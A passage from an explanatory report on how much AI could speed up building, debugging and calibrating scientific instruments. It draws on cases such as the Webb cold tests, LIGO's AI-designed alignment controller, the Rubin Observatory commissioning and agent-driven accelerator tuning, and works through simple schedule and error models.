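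Fabricant learned this while buying a set of large lenses to widen the field of view of the MMT, a 6.5-meter telescope in Arizona. The maker had trouble getting one surface into the right shape and argued that it already met the specification. Fabricant pointed to page 26 of his 40-page document, which covered this case. The maker's team admitted they hadn't looked at the document since writing their proposal.

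Fabricant doesn't quantify the delay, but the maker has to do more polishing and measuring to correct the surface, and the customer's engineers have to spend time arguing about it. Any work that needs the lens also has to wait, unless its schedule has slack. If one surface left ten engineers idle for three months, the project would lose two and a half person-years of work.

AI could have prevented part of this by checking each measurement against an entire 40-page specification on the day it was taken. Fabricant recommends discussing the key points directly with the people who will do the work. Both would help prevent misunderstandings, but the surface would still have been just as hard to polish.

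### AI-designed components that people have built

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University uses AI to design radio-frequency chips, which send and receive signals in phones, radar and satellite links. According to SciTechDaily, the group's 2024 paper covered metal structures that guide the signals and were designed together with the circuits of broadband amplifiers. Designing whole chips was still a goal.

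Toohey (2026) reports in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. The newer software produces a layout ready for fabrication in about six minutes. According to TechNews (2026), a Taiwanese technology site, experienced engineers usually spend several months repeatedly simulating and adjusting a design.

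The six minutes cover only the design. An unusual pattern goes through the same deposition, printing and etching as a conventional one, and nothing in either report suggests that the wafers came back from the factory sooner. If design previously took three months, and fabrication and testing took another six months, AI made designing the component roughly 20,000 times as fast but the whole process only 1.5 times as fast.

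AI has also designed a working part for cameras. Most color cameras cover their pixels with red, green and blue filters, which absorb most of the light. Hyoseok Park and collaborators replaced the filters with a *metasurface*, a layer of tiny silicon-nitride pillars that steers each color to the right pixel. *AI-designed metasurface could make cameras far more light-efficient* (Mabey, 2026) reports that the finished device transmitted 88.8 percent of the light, compared with 24.7 percent for the conventional filters, although some colors still mixed and the images lost a little sharpness.

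To find the pattern, the team trained a neural network on 140,000 simulated structures and used it to search 40 million candidates. The network evaluated each candidate about 230,000 times as fast as the original simulation, but the overall saving was smaller because the team first had to run the 140,000 simulations. Simulating every candidate would have taken about 290 times as many. The network can design metasurfaces for other detector layouts without new training, so later designs should require much less computation.

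Here too, the reported speed-up applies to the search, not to making the pillars. But the AI-designed component was much better, which can save time indirectly. A camera that wastes less light may be able to use a smaller lens from a catalog instead of a custom one. Nobody seems to have measured such a saving in a finished instrument yet.

### How to shorten lead times

Queues, scarce suppliers and small orders are commercial limits, so people could in principle remove them. With more suppliers, a builder could choose one with free capacity, or order a critical part from two. If each of the two had a 30 percent chance of being late, independently of the other, both would be late only 9 percent of the time.

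Three suppliers would need outside funding. Kaiser gave up custom gratings because the market was too small for one company, and dividing the same orders among three would make each weaker. Smee and Hill therefore propose that the US National Science Foundation fund technology centers, such as the North Carolina grating laboratory, for parts that have few sources. Orders from Europe and Japan would cover some of the cost. The centers would need steady funding and several years to train people, so they would not help an instrument already waiting for its grating.

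Automated workshops could run through the night and reduce the load on each machine. They would need robots to load the metal, standard ways of clamping it, automatic inspection, and drawings that a machine can interpret without the designer's help. AI is well suited to preparing the drawings and cutting paths. The time savings would be largest for brackets and plates, and small for a mirror that has to cool.

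Standard parts shorten lead times most directly, because they already exist. They also let a project repeat a design. VIRUS, an instrument on the Hobby-Eberly Telescope in Texas, consists of 156 copies of one spectrograph channel, and its builders first tested a prototype on a smaller telescope. Suppliers also prefer an order for many identical lenses to an order for one. But a standard part may be slightly worse than a custom one, which rules it out for some measurements.

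AI design labor makes the compromise easier, since a search program can include delivery time in its score and look for a layout that works with parts in stock. The four-task schedule for the flame spectrometer shows how much this could matter. With the custom grating, which takes 16 weeks, eliminating the time for optical design and software saved only four weeks. With a catalog grating that arrives in two weeks, the original schedule would take

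4 + max(2, 10) + 3 = 17 weeks,

and eliminating the same two desk tasks would bring it down to five, a saving of 12 weeks.

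## Integration, testing and debugging

Once the parts arrive, the builders have to make them work together. According to GAO, NASA's projects are most likely to find problems and fall behind schedule in this phase, which fits the records of instruments whose delays came mostly after design approval. AI could speed up the part of the work that involves reasoning about what went wrong. The rest is taking hardware apart, making new parts and rerunning the tests.

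### Why faults appear when parts are joined

A part can pass every test by itself and still cause trouble in the finished instrument, because other parts heat it, shake it, block its light or put electrical noise on its wires. An instrument with m subsystems has m(m − 1)/2 pairs that could disturb one another, so ten subsystems make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. If each of the 45 pairs has a 98 percent chance of being free of trouble, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them are is

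0.98⁴⁵ ≈ 40 percent.

Simulation can predict some of these disturbances, but not how well people will put the parts together. When engineers shook the telescope and instruments of the James Webb Space Telescope to imitate a launch, they heard a loud bang. *The James Webb Space Telescope Mission* (2023) traces the bang to a joint in one of the mirror's folding wings. The joint should have been clamped tight but had opened slightly. It was undamaged, and the team changed the procedure for setting the clamping force.

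Faults also become harder to reach as more of the instrument is assembled. NASA's Laser Communications Relay Demonstration, an experiment in sending data by laser, had capacitors fitted backwards in its modems. This would have been a small repair on a workbench, but the team noticed the fault only from odd test data after installing the modems in the instrument, and had to remove, correct and reinstall them.

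### The usual order of work

Builders therefore start with the smallest units they can test. Fabricant considers the subsystem stage the best time to find and correct problems, but the electronics and software needed for testing must already work when the subsystem's parts arrive. Builders often also have to design special fixtures to hold or lift the pieces. He advises them to watch each subsystem run, listen for strange noises and never ignore an anomaly, because hardware faults don't fix themselves.

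If the builders of the flame spectrometer assemble it one subsystem at a time and test after each addition, a new fault probably involves the subsystem they added last. Joining all the subsystems at once would save a few tests, but a fault could then involve any pair of them.

Engineers then run environmental tests, which expose the instrument to the conditions it will face. A ground-based instrument may have to withstand tilting and temperature changes, and a space instrument has to survive vibration, loud noise, vacuum and extreme cold. Engineers check that everything works before and after each test, so they know which test caused any damage.

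Testing the largest possible assembly under every condition is often impractical. *The James Webb Space Telescope* describes a plan to check Webb's performance step by step during assembly, stopping at the highest level of assembly that was good enough for each requirement. Engineers cold-tested the telescope and its instruments together, but never the complete observatory with its spacecraft and sunshield.

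When a test fails, the team diagnoses the fault, repairs it and tests again. It may have to wait for the test equipment. The contractor for Landsat 9, a satellite that photographs land surfaces, let another spacecraft with an earlier launch date use equipment that Landsat 9 needed. The two projects had booked different times, but late parts pushed them into the same slot.

### A model of repeated repairs

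If the rounds of repair follow one another, the total time is

T = n(a + r + q),

where n is the number of rounds, a the weeks of analysis in each round, r the weeks to remake the hardware, including any wait for replacement parts, and q the weeks to reassemble and retest. The table starts from an invented but plausible case, with five rounds of three, six and two weeks:

| Change | Rounds | Weeks per round | Total weeks |
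|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 11 | 55 |
| Analysis takes one working day (0.2 weeks) | 5 | 8.2 | 41 |
| New parts take three weeks instead of six | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| Three rounds instead of five | 3 | 11 | 33 |
| Three rounds and one-day analysis | 3 | 8.2 | about 25 |

Making the analysis 15 times as fast makes the whole process only 1.3 times as fast. Getting replacement parts in half the time would save slightly more. Better analysis saves more time than either, because it avoids whole rounds of analysis, remaking and retesting.

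The number of rounds depends on how often a repair works. Suppose each round has a chance p of success. The builders always need one round, and with probability 1 − p they end up where they started, expecting another n rounds. So

n = 1 + (1 − p)n, which gives n = 1/p.

If each round has a one-in-five chance of fixing the fault, projects need five rounds on average. Cutting that average to three requires a one-in-three chance. With a one-in-five chance, a fifth of projects succeed in the first round, about a third need more than five rounds, and 11 percent still have the fault after ten.

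The formula assumes that p is constant, which is too simple. A failed repair usually rules something out, so the next one should be more likely to work. But fixing one fault can uncover another, and then the count starts again.

Some of the analysis time also goes to physical work. If the engineers need another measurement to tell two causes apart, or have to open the instrument and look inside, AI can't finish the analysis in a day.

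### Trying several repairs at once

A team can also build and test several versions of a repair in the same round. If k versions succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For four versions with p = 0.2, that is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59,

and the expected number of rounds falls from 5 to 1/0.59, or 1.7. The total drops from 55 weeks to 19. The team makes almost seven versions on average instead of five, so it buys about a third more hardware and finishes in about a third of the time. Designing four versions takes more labor than designing one, and AI could make that labor cheap.

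This only works if the workshop can make four versions as quickly as one, and if there are enough test benches to test them all at the same time. With a single bench, the four tests take eight weeks instead of two, and the expected total rises from 19 weeks to as much as 29.

Shared faults do similar damage. Suppose the 20 percent chance of success combines a 40 percent chance that the diagnosis is right with a 50 percent chance that a repair based on a right diagnosis works. If all four versions rely on the same diagnosis, the chance that one of them succeeds is

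0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁴) = 0.375,

so the team needs 2.7 rounds on average, even if it thinks of a fresh diagnosis each time. A hundred versions would still take 2.5 rounds. It is better to base the four versions on different diagnoses. Four copies of one AI model might well agree on the same wrong diagnosis, as might four engineers who have worked together for years.

Parallel repairs work well for small parts such as brackets, circuit boards and lens mounts. For a one-of-a-kind telescope, the closest substitute is practicing the repair on spare parts.

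### The cold tests of the Webb telescope

NASA's Webb telescope uses a 6.5-meter main mirror made of 18 segments to observe infrared light. It has to work at around 40 degrees above absolute zero, because a warm telescope would glow at the wavelengths it observes. The only cold test of the complete telescope and its instruments took place in Chamber A at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, a vacuum chamber built for the Apollo program.

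The team first rehearsed on a partial copy of the telescope called Pathfinder, built from two spare mirror segments, a spare secondary mirror and a spare support structure. It ran three cold tests on Pathfinder in the same chamber in 2015 and 2016, while other engineers were still assembling and testing the real telescope at Goddard. As a result, much of the debugging did not lengthen the schedule. One rehearsal showed that vibration in the chamber blurred the images, so the team switched to a method that uses the average positions of spots of light over long exposures and didn't have to invent it during the real test.

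That test began on July 13, 2017, and ended on October 21. Kimble, Feinberg and colleagues (2018), in *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) optical telescope element and integrated science instrument*, give the length of each phase:

| Phase | Days | Length in days |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping out the air, checks at room temperature | 0–8 | 9 |
| Cooling | 9–40 | 32 |
| Tests in the cold | 41–75 | 35 |
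| Warming | 76–95 | 20 |
| Last checks, letting the air back in | 96–100 | 5 |

Cooling and warming took 52 days, about half the total. In a vacuum, the telescope loses most of its heat by radiation, which is proportional to the fourth power of temperature, so a surface at 40 degrees above absolute zero radiates about 3,000 times less than it would at room temperature. Cooling too unevenly could have strained the structure, and cooling parts in the wrong order could have left ice on the optics. Heaters kept most of the instruments at 165 degrees above absolute zero until the structure around them had dropped below 140, so that any water would freeze on the structure instead.

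Better planning saved some of this time. Before the test, the thermal engineers predicted 33.3 days for cooling and 28.4 for warming. In *Thermal Considerations for Reducing the Cooldown and Warmup Duration*, Yang, Glazer and colleagues (2017) found that they could save up to three days of cooling and up to a week of warming by adjusting the heaters and the chamber's cooling rate and by questioning old safety limits. That is at most 16 percent of the two phases combined. Letting in some helium gas to carry the heat away might have saved more, but they ruled it out as unsafe for the hardware. AI could do this kind of planning, and could probably redo it every hour as new temperatures came in, but it couldn't make the telescope radiate heat faster.

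The test revealed several faults:

| What the team saw | Cause | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The mirror's shape oscillated over tens of minutes | Heaters on an electronics compartment, whose test mounts were stiffer than the flight mounts | Later tests confirmed the cause |
| The shape drifted for hours after a shutter opened | Light shields and blankets had shrunk tight in the cold | Engineers restored slack in the light shield |
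| One segment was distorted | A blanket was pressing on a target used only for the test | Moving the segment back 2 millimeters greatly reduced it |
| Images in one camera channel shifted | One loose bond in the mount of a small mirror | A review board decided not to repair it |
| An electronics box lost contact at times | Very likely poor connections in the test equipment | The flight hardware was unharmed |
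| Segments suddenly tilted by tiny amounts | Probably stress released as the structure cooled | Similar events occur in space |

Three of the six problems came from equipment that would never fly, but the team still had to investigate them. To find the cause of the oscillation, they reduced the temperature variation the heaters allowed from one degree either way to a quarter of a degree. The swings in the mirror's shape shrank from 125 nanometers to 35, which suggested that the heaters were the cause. AI might have proposed this experiment at once, but the engineers would still have had to watch several slow cycles. To prove that the stiff mounts were responsible, they had to change the stiffness, which they did at room temperature after the cold test.

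No fault required a second cold test, which would have taken far longer than 100 days. The telescope entered the chamber on June 20 (ESA, *JWST OTIS enters Chamber A*, 2017) and was removed on December 1 (ESA, *James Webb Space Telescope emerging from Chamber A*), so one test occupied the chamber for 164 days. The most valuable analyses showed that a repair was unnecessary, as with the loose bond. When a round of testing takes five months, an AI that could reliably tell harmless faults from serious ones would save much more time than one that only found causes faster.

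Webb lost more time in later work. In June 2018 NASA delayed the launch by 29 months, from October 2018 to March 2021, and added $828 million to the cost. GAO's 2020 assessment doesn't divide the delay by cause, so the full 29 months can't be attributed to integration and testing.

In 2019, two parts of the spacecraft's communication system shut down unexpectedly during tests. Finding the causes and possible solutions used up 120 days of the time NASA had set aside for delays. That is about 17 weeks of analysis, compared with three in the example above. Faulty workmanship probably caused at least one of the failures. AI could have read the test data sooner, but drawings don't show bad workmanship, so somebody has to examine the part itself.

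The contractor also learned through another program that a type of bolt didn't meet its specifications. Webb already had 501 of them, and engineers had to test their strength before deciding which to replace. By October 2019, NASA estimated a 12 percent chance of launching in March 2021, and Webb launched in December 2021.

### Hunting for noise at LIGO

LIGO's detectors worked but were less sensitive than designed. The first generation opened in 1999 and didn't reach its intended sensitivity until around the end of 2005. The rebuilt detectors made the first detection of gravitational waves in 2015, but in 2024 engineers were still trying to remove noise that limited their sensitivity at low frequencies.

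Noise sources are hard to separate because the detector records only their sum. Independent sources add up as

N = √(N₁² + N₂² + N₃² + …).

If the two largest noise sources have strengths of 10 and 8, their total is 12.8. Removing the weaker one lowers the total only to 10, while removing the stronger one lowers it to 8 and leaves the weaker one limiting the detector. A team can therefore do excellent work on the wrong source for months and see little change, and after fixing the right one, it still has to start on the next.

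One stubborn source of noise was the system that keeps the mirrors aligned, which Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*. Each mirror hangs from a chain of pendulums, which block most ground vibration above 10 hertz (cycles per second). Below about 3 hertz, sensors have to measure the mirror's tilt and motors have to correct it. But between 10 and 30 hertz, the sensors produce far more noise than signal, and the controller that drives the motors turns some of that noise into motion of the mirror. A weaker controller would shake the mirror less but might lose control of it.

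Engineers had improved the controller for more than a decade, but it still fell short of its target. Buchli and colleagues describe reducing low-frequency control noise as years of hard work. They don't say how that time was split between thinking and measuring, but they explain why measuring was slow. To learn how a mirror responds, engineers have to push it, which they can't do while LIGO is observing. If they push too hard, the laser light stops resonating in the detector, and recovery takes 30 to 90 minutes. The laser also warms the mirrors and changes their curvature, so they take a few hours to settle after each change in laser power.

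### Deep Loop Shaping

In 2024, researchers from Google DeepMind, LIGO and the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy used AI to design a new controller for the most difficult of the alignment loops. Their method, Deep Loop Shaping, works in four steps:

1. Engineers push the mirrors gently, measure the response and build a simulation from the data.
2. A neural network practices controlling the simulated mirrors. It sees recent measurements of the tilt and chooses a correction 256 times a second.
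3. The training program scores the network on good alignment at low frequencies, little motion between 8 and 30 hertz, and no excess motion above that. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies them.
4. The researchers test the finished network against varied simulated conditions, then load it into LIGO's existing control computer.

Multiplying the scores prevents the network from neglecting one goal to do better on another. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 multiply to about 0.08, so a controller that holds the mirror still at low frequencies but shakes it at 20 hertz gets almost no reward. The training program also varied the ground motion and the frequency at which the mirrors became unstable, because a network trained under one set of conditions might fail when the real detector changed.

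The team first tried the method on part of a smaller prototype at Caltech, which was easier to book than LIGO. It then ran controllers on the LIGO detector in Livingston, Louisiana, on April 26, August 8 and December 5, 2024. The December controller cut control noise between 10 and 30 hertz more than 30-fold, and up to 100-fold at some frequencies.

The whole detector didn't become 30 times as sensitive. If control noise and all other noise had been equally strong, removing the control noise would have reduced total noise by about 29 percent. LIGO also has many other control loops. The December comparison lasted a little over ten minutes and the longest test so far about an hour, but an observing run lasts for months.

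The result still shows what AI can do when a repair needs no new hardware. In the earlier example, a software-only repair has r = 0, so five rounds take 25 weeks. One-day analysis cuts this to 11 weeks, a speed-up factor of 2.3 instead of 1.3. Once the simulation exists, Deep Loop Shaping can automate controller design, but it still depends on measurements of the real detector. More than seven months passed between the first and last of the three tests, although the paper doesn't report how much of that was spent waiting for time on the instrument.

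It also shows why the tests can't be skipped. Other controllers, which the team designed with a conventional optimization method, performed about as well as the neural network in simulation. But the team considered them unfit for the real observatory because they were unstable on their own and corrected disturbances too aggressively.

### Can AI choose better experiments?

Reducing the number of rounds requires good judgment about what to test next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. An AI or a human expert decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results. A separate AI system wrote and ran the code, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison.

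Each participant could use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours of computing. At least two of the 24 experts tried each task. The score was the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the AI needed. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

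If AI could reduce hardware repairs by the same factor, the five rounds would fall to 2.2 and the 55 weeks to 24, even if analysis got no faster. There are several reasons to doubt that AI could do this.

The study counted only the time the processor was busy, so it left out the time spent writing code for each experiment. The corresponding work on an instrument is making and fitting the parts, which takes more than half of each round in the example. A well-chosen short experiment saves computing time, but a ten-minute measurement in Chamber A requires the same month of cooling as a ten-day one.

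The tasks also gave quick and clear feedback. Scoring a result usually took less than ten minutes, and a higher score meant real progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, the efficiency of two older models fell to 49 and 40 percent of its previous value. Neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts used for comparison had been able to see their scores. But an engineer looking at a blurred image is closer to the situation of the models with hidden scores, without a score to show whether tightening a screw helped find the cause.

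Hardware faults often come and go, so they are easy to misjudge. The strongest experts in the study began by measuring how much results varied between runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated experiments. On a telescope whose mirror segments occasionally tilt by themselves, failing to repeat tests could lead a team to credit a repair that did nothing.

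An AI would also know less about its experiment when debugging hardware than when debugging software. In the software tasks, the computer ran what the code specified, but in the Webb test, a blanket was unexpectedly touching a target, and a thermal model had left out the contact between a bracket and the structure. An AI, like a person, can't reason from facts that aren't in the data, so its diagnosis may depend on someone adding a sensor or sending a photograph.

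One advantage of slow hardware is that it gives an AI a lot of time to think. Jaffe and Sherburn had an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep working while its experiments ran. It searched the literature more widely, wrote down predictions and decided in advance when to stop a failing experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain may have been chance. Those experiments lasted only hours. During a six-week wait for a replacement part, an AI could work through every recorded anomaly and simulate hundreds of possible causes, and the engineers could have the next measurements planned before the part arrived.

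## Commissioning and calibration against known standards

Once the builders have fixed the last known fault, nobody yet knows how accurate the instrument's readings are. AI could do many of the calculations needed to find out, but some of the measurements they require take months or years, however quickly anyone analyzes them.

### From working hardware to trusted readings

The team with the flame spectrometer might work through six steps:

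1. Tune the instrument, by adjusting the mirrors until the lines are as sharp as the simulation predicted.
2. Measure a known source, such as a lamp with a certified brightness.
3. Model the response, with a formula that converts each pixel's signal into brightness and corrects for stray light and the camera's temperature.
4. Estimate the errors. *Random error* scatters repeated readings around their average, while *systematic error* shifts them all the same way.
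5. Repeat the measurements under other conditions, such as on a hot afternoon.
6. Compare the results with an independent instrument. A thin thermocouple wire disturbs the flame a little, but it measures temperature by a completely different principle.

Because the spectrometer works from brightness ratios, a small error in the ratio R of two lines changes the temperature T by about

δT = (kT² / ΔE) × (δR / R),

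where k is Boltzmann's constant and ΔE is the difference in energy between the molecular states that emit the two lines. For a flame at 2,500 kelvin and an energy difference of 0.3 electronvolts, a 2 percent error in the ratio shifts the temperature by 36 degrees, most of the 50 degrees that the requirement allows. If the error comes from the lamp's certificate, repeating the measurement won't reveal it, because every reading contains the same error.

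### Why precision takes so long

Random error falls with the square root of measuring time. If one hour of measuring leaves an error of σ₁, then t hours leave

σ(t) = σ₁ / √t.

An instrument that reaches 1 percent in one hour therefore needs

(1 / 0.01)² = 10,000 hours

to reach 0.01 percent, or about 417 days without a break.

Identical copies can share out that time. Ten of them would need 42 days, and a hundred would need about four. But copies don't remove an error that they all have in common, such as a mistake in the lamp they were all calibrated with. With N copies and a common error s, the total error is

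√(σ₁² / (N t) + s²).

Suppose the common error is 0.1 percent:

| Total hours, over all copies | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.00% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.10% |

The last 9,900 hours hardly improve the result. The team would do better to stop after 100 hours and look for the common error, perhaps by borrowing a lamp from another standards laboratory.

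Better analysis can shorten the averaging time too. This time is proportional to the square of σ₁, so software that removed 20 percent of the noise from each hour's data would cut it by 36 percent, from 417 days to 267.

Reducing a systematic error can save even more time. Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, is preparing to send an intense beam of neutrinos to a distant detector, and uncertainty about the number of neutrinos in the beam will limit the results. *AI-driven neutrino diagnostics and radiation-hard beam instrumentation for next-generation neutrino experiments* (2025) projects that better monitoring could cut this uncertainty from 5 percent to 1 percent. That might let physicists discover a difference between neutrinos and their antimatter counterparts four to six years sooner. The beam doesn't exist yet, so this is only a forecast.

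### Drift and missing standards

Averaging works only if the instrument stays stable. If its sensitivity falls by 0.001 percent a day, the total drop over 417 days is about 0.4 percent, some 40 times the random error that the long measurement was meant to reach. The team therefore has to keep remeasuring the standard, and it can't characterize a slow drift until enough time has passed for the drift to show.

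An error that follows the seasons takes a year to complete one cycle. After one year it can be hard to distinguish from steady aging, so a second year is often necessary. A team can put a small instrument such as a flame spectrometer in a climate chamber and take it through a year's range of temperatures in a week, but this isn't possible for a mountaintop observatory.

A new kind of measurement may have no standard to calibrate against. When LIGO began operating, nobody had recorded a gravitational wave, so there was none of known strength to use. Its physicists instead push the mirrors with a second laser of known power and calculate how far they should move. This checks how the detector responds to a moving mirror, but the link between the mirror's motion and a gravitational wave comes from theory.

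Satellites that map the faint microwave glow left over from the early universe can be calibrated using the Earth's motion around the Sun. The Earth moves at 30 kilometers per second, which makes the glow look about 0.27 thousandths of a degree warmer in the direction of travel. Physicists know that figure very accurately, but the direction of travel takes a year to complete a full circle.

### A satellite calibrated against the Moon

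SeaWiFS, a *radiometer* (an instrument that measures the amount of light), observed the color of the oceans for NASA from 1997 to 2010. Oceanographers used its data to estimate how much plankton the water contained. About 90 percent of the light that reaches a satellite over the open ocean comes from the atmosphere, so an error of 0.1 percent in the total measurement becomes an error of about 1 percent in the light from the water. Engineers calibrated SeaWiFS before launch, but its sensitivity kept changing in orbit, and one near-infrared channel became more than 10 percent less sensitive.

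To track these changes, NASA turned the spacecraft once a month to scan the Moon, whose surface reflects almost exactly the same share of sunlight from year to year. But the Moon's brightness also depends on its phase and on which parts of it face the satellite. To use the Moon as a standard, the US Geological Survey had to observe it from Arizona for years and build a model that corrects for both effects.

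The corrected monthly readings scattered by about 0.13 percent. For a steady drift, the uncertainty in the yearly rate after T years of monthly readings is roughly

0.13% / T^(3/2).

The precision is 0.13 percent per year after one year and 0.016 percent per year after four. If a better model of the Moon had halved the scatter in the readings, NASA would have reached any given precision in 37 percent less time. AI could plausibly help with such a model, but NASA would still have to wait for the remaining months of readings.

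The Moon was more useful for tracking changes than for measuring absolute brightness, since SeaWiFS and the lunar model disagreed by 2 to 3 percent. To set the absolute scale, NASA compared the satellite's data with measurements from a buoy near the Hawaiian island of Lanai. NASA used only comparisons made under clear skies and at a good viewing angle, and the calibration settled after about 20 to 40 of them. If a site provides 15 a year, collecting 40 takes more than two and a half years.

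Oceanographers could use the data sooner because NASA released early results, then reprocessed the whole record several times as the calibration improved. This works when later corrections can fix earlier data, and it lets scientists start using the data before much of the calibration is finished.

### From first images to survey at the Rubin Observatory

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile has an 8.4-meter telescope and the largest digital camera ever built for astronomy. It was designed mainly for a ten-year survey of the southern sky. *An Interim Report on the On-Sky Commissioning Campaign with LSSTCam* (Bechtol, 2025) gives the dates of the first observing campaign, *Rubin Observatory Update* (Blum, 2026) gives the next two milestones, and *2026-07-10 Early Operations Update -> Start of LSST* (Rubin Observatory, 2026) gives the start of the survey.

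| Date | Event | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | First night on the sky with the survey camera | |
| September 21, 2025 | End of the first campaign | 159 |
| October 25, 2025 | Handover from construction to operations | 34 |
| February 24, 2026 | First public alerts about changes in the sky | 122 |
| June 29, 2026 | The survey begins | 125 |

The total is 440 days, or more than 14 months. In an early version of the start criteria, *Criteria to start the Legacy Survey of Space and Time*, Blum, Claver and colleagues (2025) expected the survey to begin before the end of 2025. Tuning after the handover took about eight months instead of the two implied by that date.

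The camera needed relatively little of this time. Using colored LEDs, a tunable laser and a light sensor inside the dome, the team found that 188 of the camera's 189 detectors worked and that about 99 percent of the usable area was good. Getting consistently sharp images from the whole telescope was harder. In their final criteria, Blum and colleagues allowed the telescope and camera to blur a star by at most 0.45 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but they listed the blur in late 2025 as 0.6 arcseconds.

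By spring 2026 it was down to between 0.39 and 0.47, according to a performance report by Rubin Observatory (2026). Star images were still too elongated, with a median ellipticity of 0.065 against a target of 0.04. The team had also not yet completed the two-week trial survey that the criteria required, mainly because it prioritized engineering tests.

The blur figure leaves out turbulent air inside the dome. Rubin Observatory's *Image Quality Improvement Plan* (2026) breaks down the sources, which add up as squares. Imperfect optics contribute 0.4 arcseconds, tracking drift 0.1, and the spreading of electrons in the detectors 0.21. Together they make

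√(0.4² + 0.1² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.46.

The dome air adds about another 0.35, bringing the total to 0.58, well above the design value of 0.4. The observatory therefore began its survey with a known shortcoming. That was a reasonable choice, because the images were already good enough for much of the planned science and the telescope would otherwise have sat idle for many nights. The calibration criteria required only that any missing data could be obtained later without spoiling the images already taken.

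Weather and hardware problems took up some of the eight months. High humidity in December and January created a risk of condensation on the telescope, so the team insulated its coolant pipes. From late January to mid-February, interruptions to the camera's utilities and a vacuum leak stopped observations.

Drift also slowed the tests. The best focus can move by a tenth of a millimeter in an hour, about ten times the range in which images stay sharp. To measure how tilting the telescope affects the optics, the team switches quickly back and forth between two angles, so that the drift affects both about equally. Rubin Observatory's *2025-12-19 Early Operations Update* (2025) reports that in December the team was also repeating its tests of filter changes on several nights to cover different conditions.

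For the remaining problems, the improvement plan separates analysis from time on the sky and from work on the building:

| Problem | Analysis and software | Dedicated time on the sky | What else it has to wait for | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor focus in two of the six filters | Correction already written | 1–2 hours per filter | About a month, since only one of the two is installed at a time | July 2026 |
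| Slow correction of the optics | New control method, tested on old data | 1–2 hours per change | Little else | December 2026 |
| Turbulent air in the dome | Little | None | More vents, cooling and insulation | May 2027 |
| Complete model of the optics | Analysis of survey data | No separate estimate | Observations in many different conditions | June 2027 |

AI could bring the second date forward most easily, because the team can test a new control method in simulation using its archive of past observations. The team is also developing neural networks that estimate optical errors from out-of-focus star images. One is trained to reproduce the existing software's estimates, and can be faster but no more accurate on average. Another is trained on simulated images, so errors in the simulation may limit its accuracy.

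The team would prefer to introduce no more than one change per night, so that it can tell what each change did. A board also has to approve each new configuration. If AI produced fifty good proposals in a day, testing them separately would take at least fifty nights, unless simulation could first eliminate most of them.

For its second preview release, the observatory collected about 30,000 exposures over 257 days, from April 24, 2025, to January 6, 2026. Processing them then took another 90 days. More computing power or better software could shorten the processing but not the observing.

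### AI tuning of particle accelerators

Accelerators are a good place to test AI on a working machine, because operators can change thousands of their settings from a computer. The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, keeps electrons circulating in a ring to supply more than 40 experimental stations with X-rays and other light. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*, Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025) connected a language-model agent to the facility's controls, which include over 230,000 signals and settings.

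A user asked the agent in plain English to vary the gap in each of the ring's adjustable magnets and measure the beam's size. The agent found the right channels, looked up the range of gaps used over the past three days, wrote the programs and plotted the results. An expert would typically need several hours to prepare such a study, and the agent did it in a few minutes.

The measurement still took about an hour. At each of 30 gap settings, in both directions, the program waited five seconds for the magnet to settle and measured for about one second. Each magnet therefore took at least

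2 × 30 × (5 + 1) = 360 seconds.

The agent made preparation about 100 times as fast. If preparation had taken four hours by hand, the whole job would have gone from five hours to a little over one, making it just under five times as fast. People still chose what to measure, and operators had to approve every action that changed the machine's settings. That approval was justified because dozens of experiments typically lose at least half an hour whenever the beam is interrupted.

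Machine learning can also reduce the number of measurements. At the SLAC laboratory in California, a method that picks the most informative measurements made tuning the beam's emittance nearly 20 times as fast, according to *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026). Emittance is a measure of how tightly the particles stay together. More recently, SLAC (2026) reported a demonstration of a language-model agent in live tuning but gave no comparison of times.

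In *Autonomous discovery of accelerator commissioning algorithms*, Hellert (2026) used an AI agent to rewrite the tuning procedure for *beam capture*, the step at which a new ring first holds a stable beam. The system tested each proposed change on 50 simulated rings with different errors and kept only changes that lowered the average number of injections. The experts' procedure needed 207.5 injections on average, and the best AI version needed 20.3.

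Most of the gain came from removing cautious or redundant steps. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because the experts designed their procedure to be robust through the later stages of commissioning, not to minimize injections. At one injection a second, the direct saving would be about three minutes. The larger benefit is that people would not have to redevelop the procedure by hand whenever the ring's design changes.

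A second trial showed that a procedure can start an instrument quickly but calibrate it badly. Hellert added faults such as magnets wired backward and dead sensors, and scored the agent on correcting errors as well as on speed. The fastest procedure captured the beam in 679 injections but left many of the errors in place. A longer one took 1,371 injections, corrected about two-thirds of the reversed connections and identified most of the dead sensors. People had defined the task, the simulated errors and both scores. They had also written the basic routines that the agent built on, and the agent did much worse without them.

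Nobody can calculate such a score on a real machine, because the hidden errors are unknown. An agent can tune for a brighter beam because a sensor measures the brightness, but it can calibrate the sensor only against something whose true value is known. *Brilliance* (2026) describes an agent that works on the modeling step by calibrating a computer model of an existing light source.

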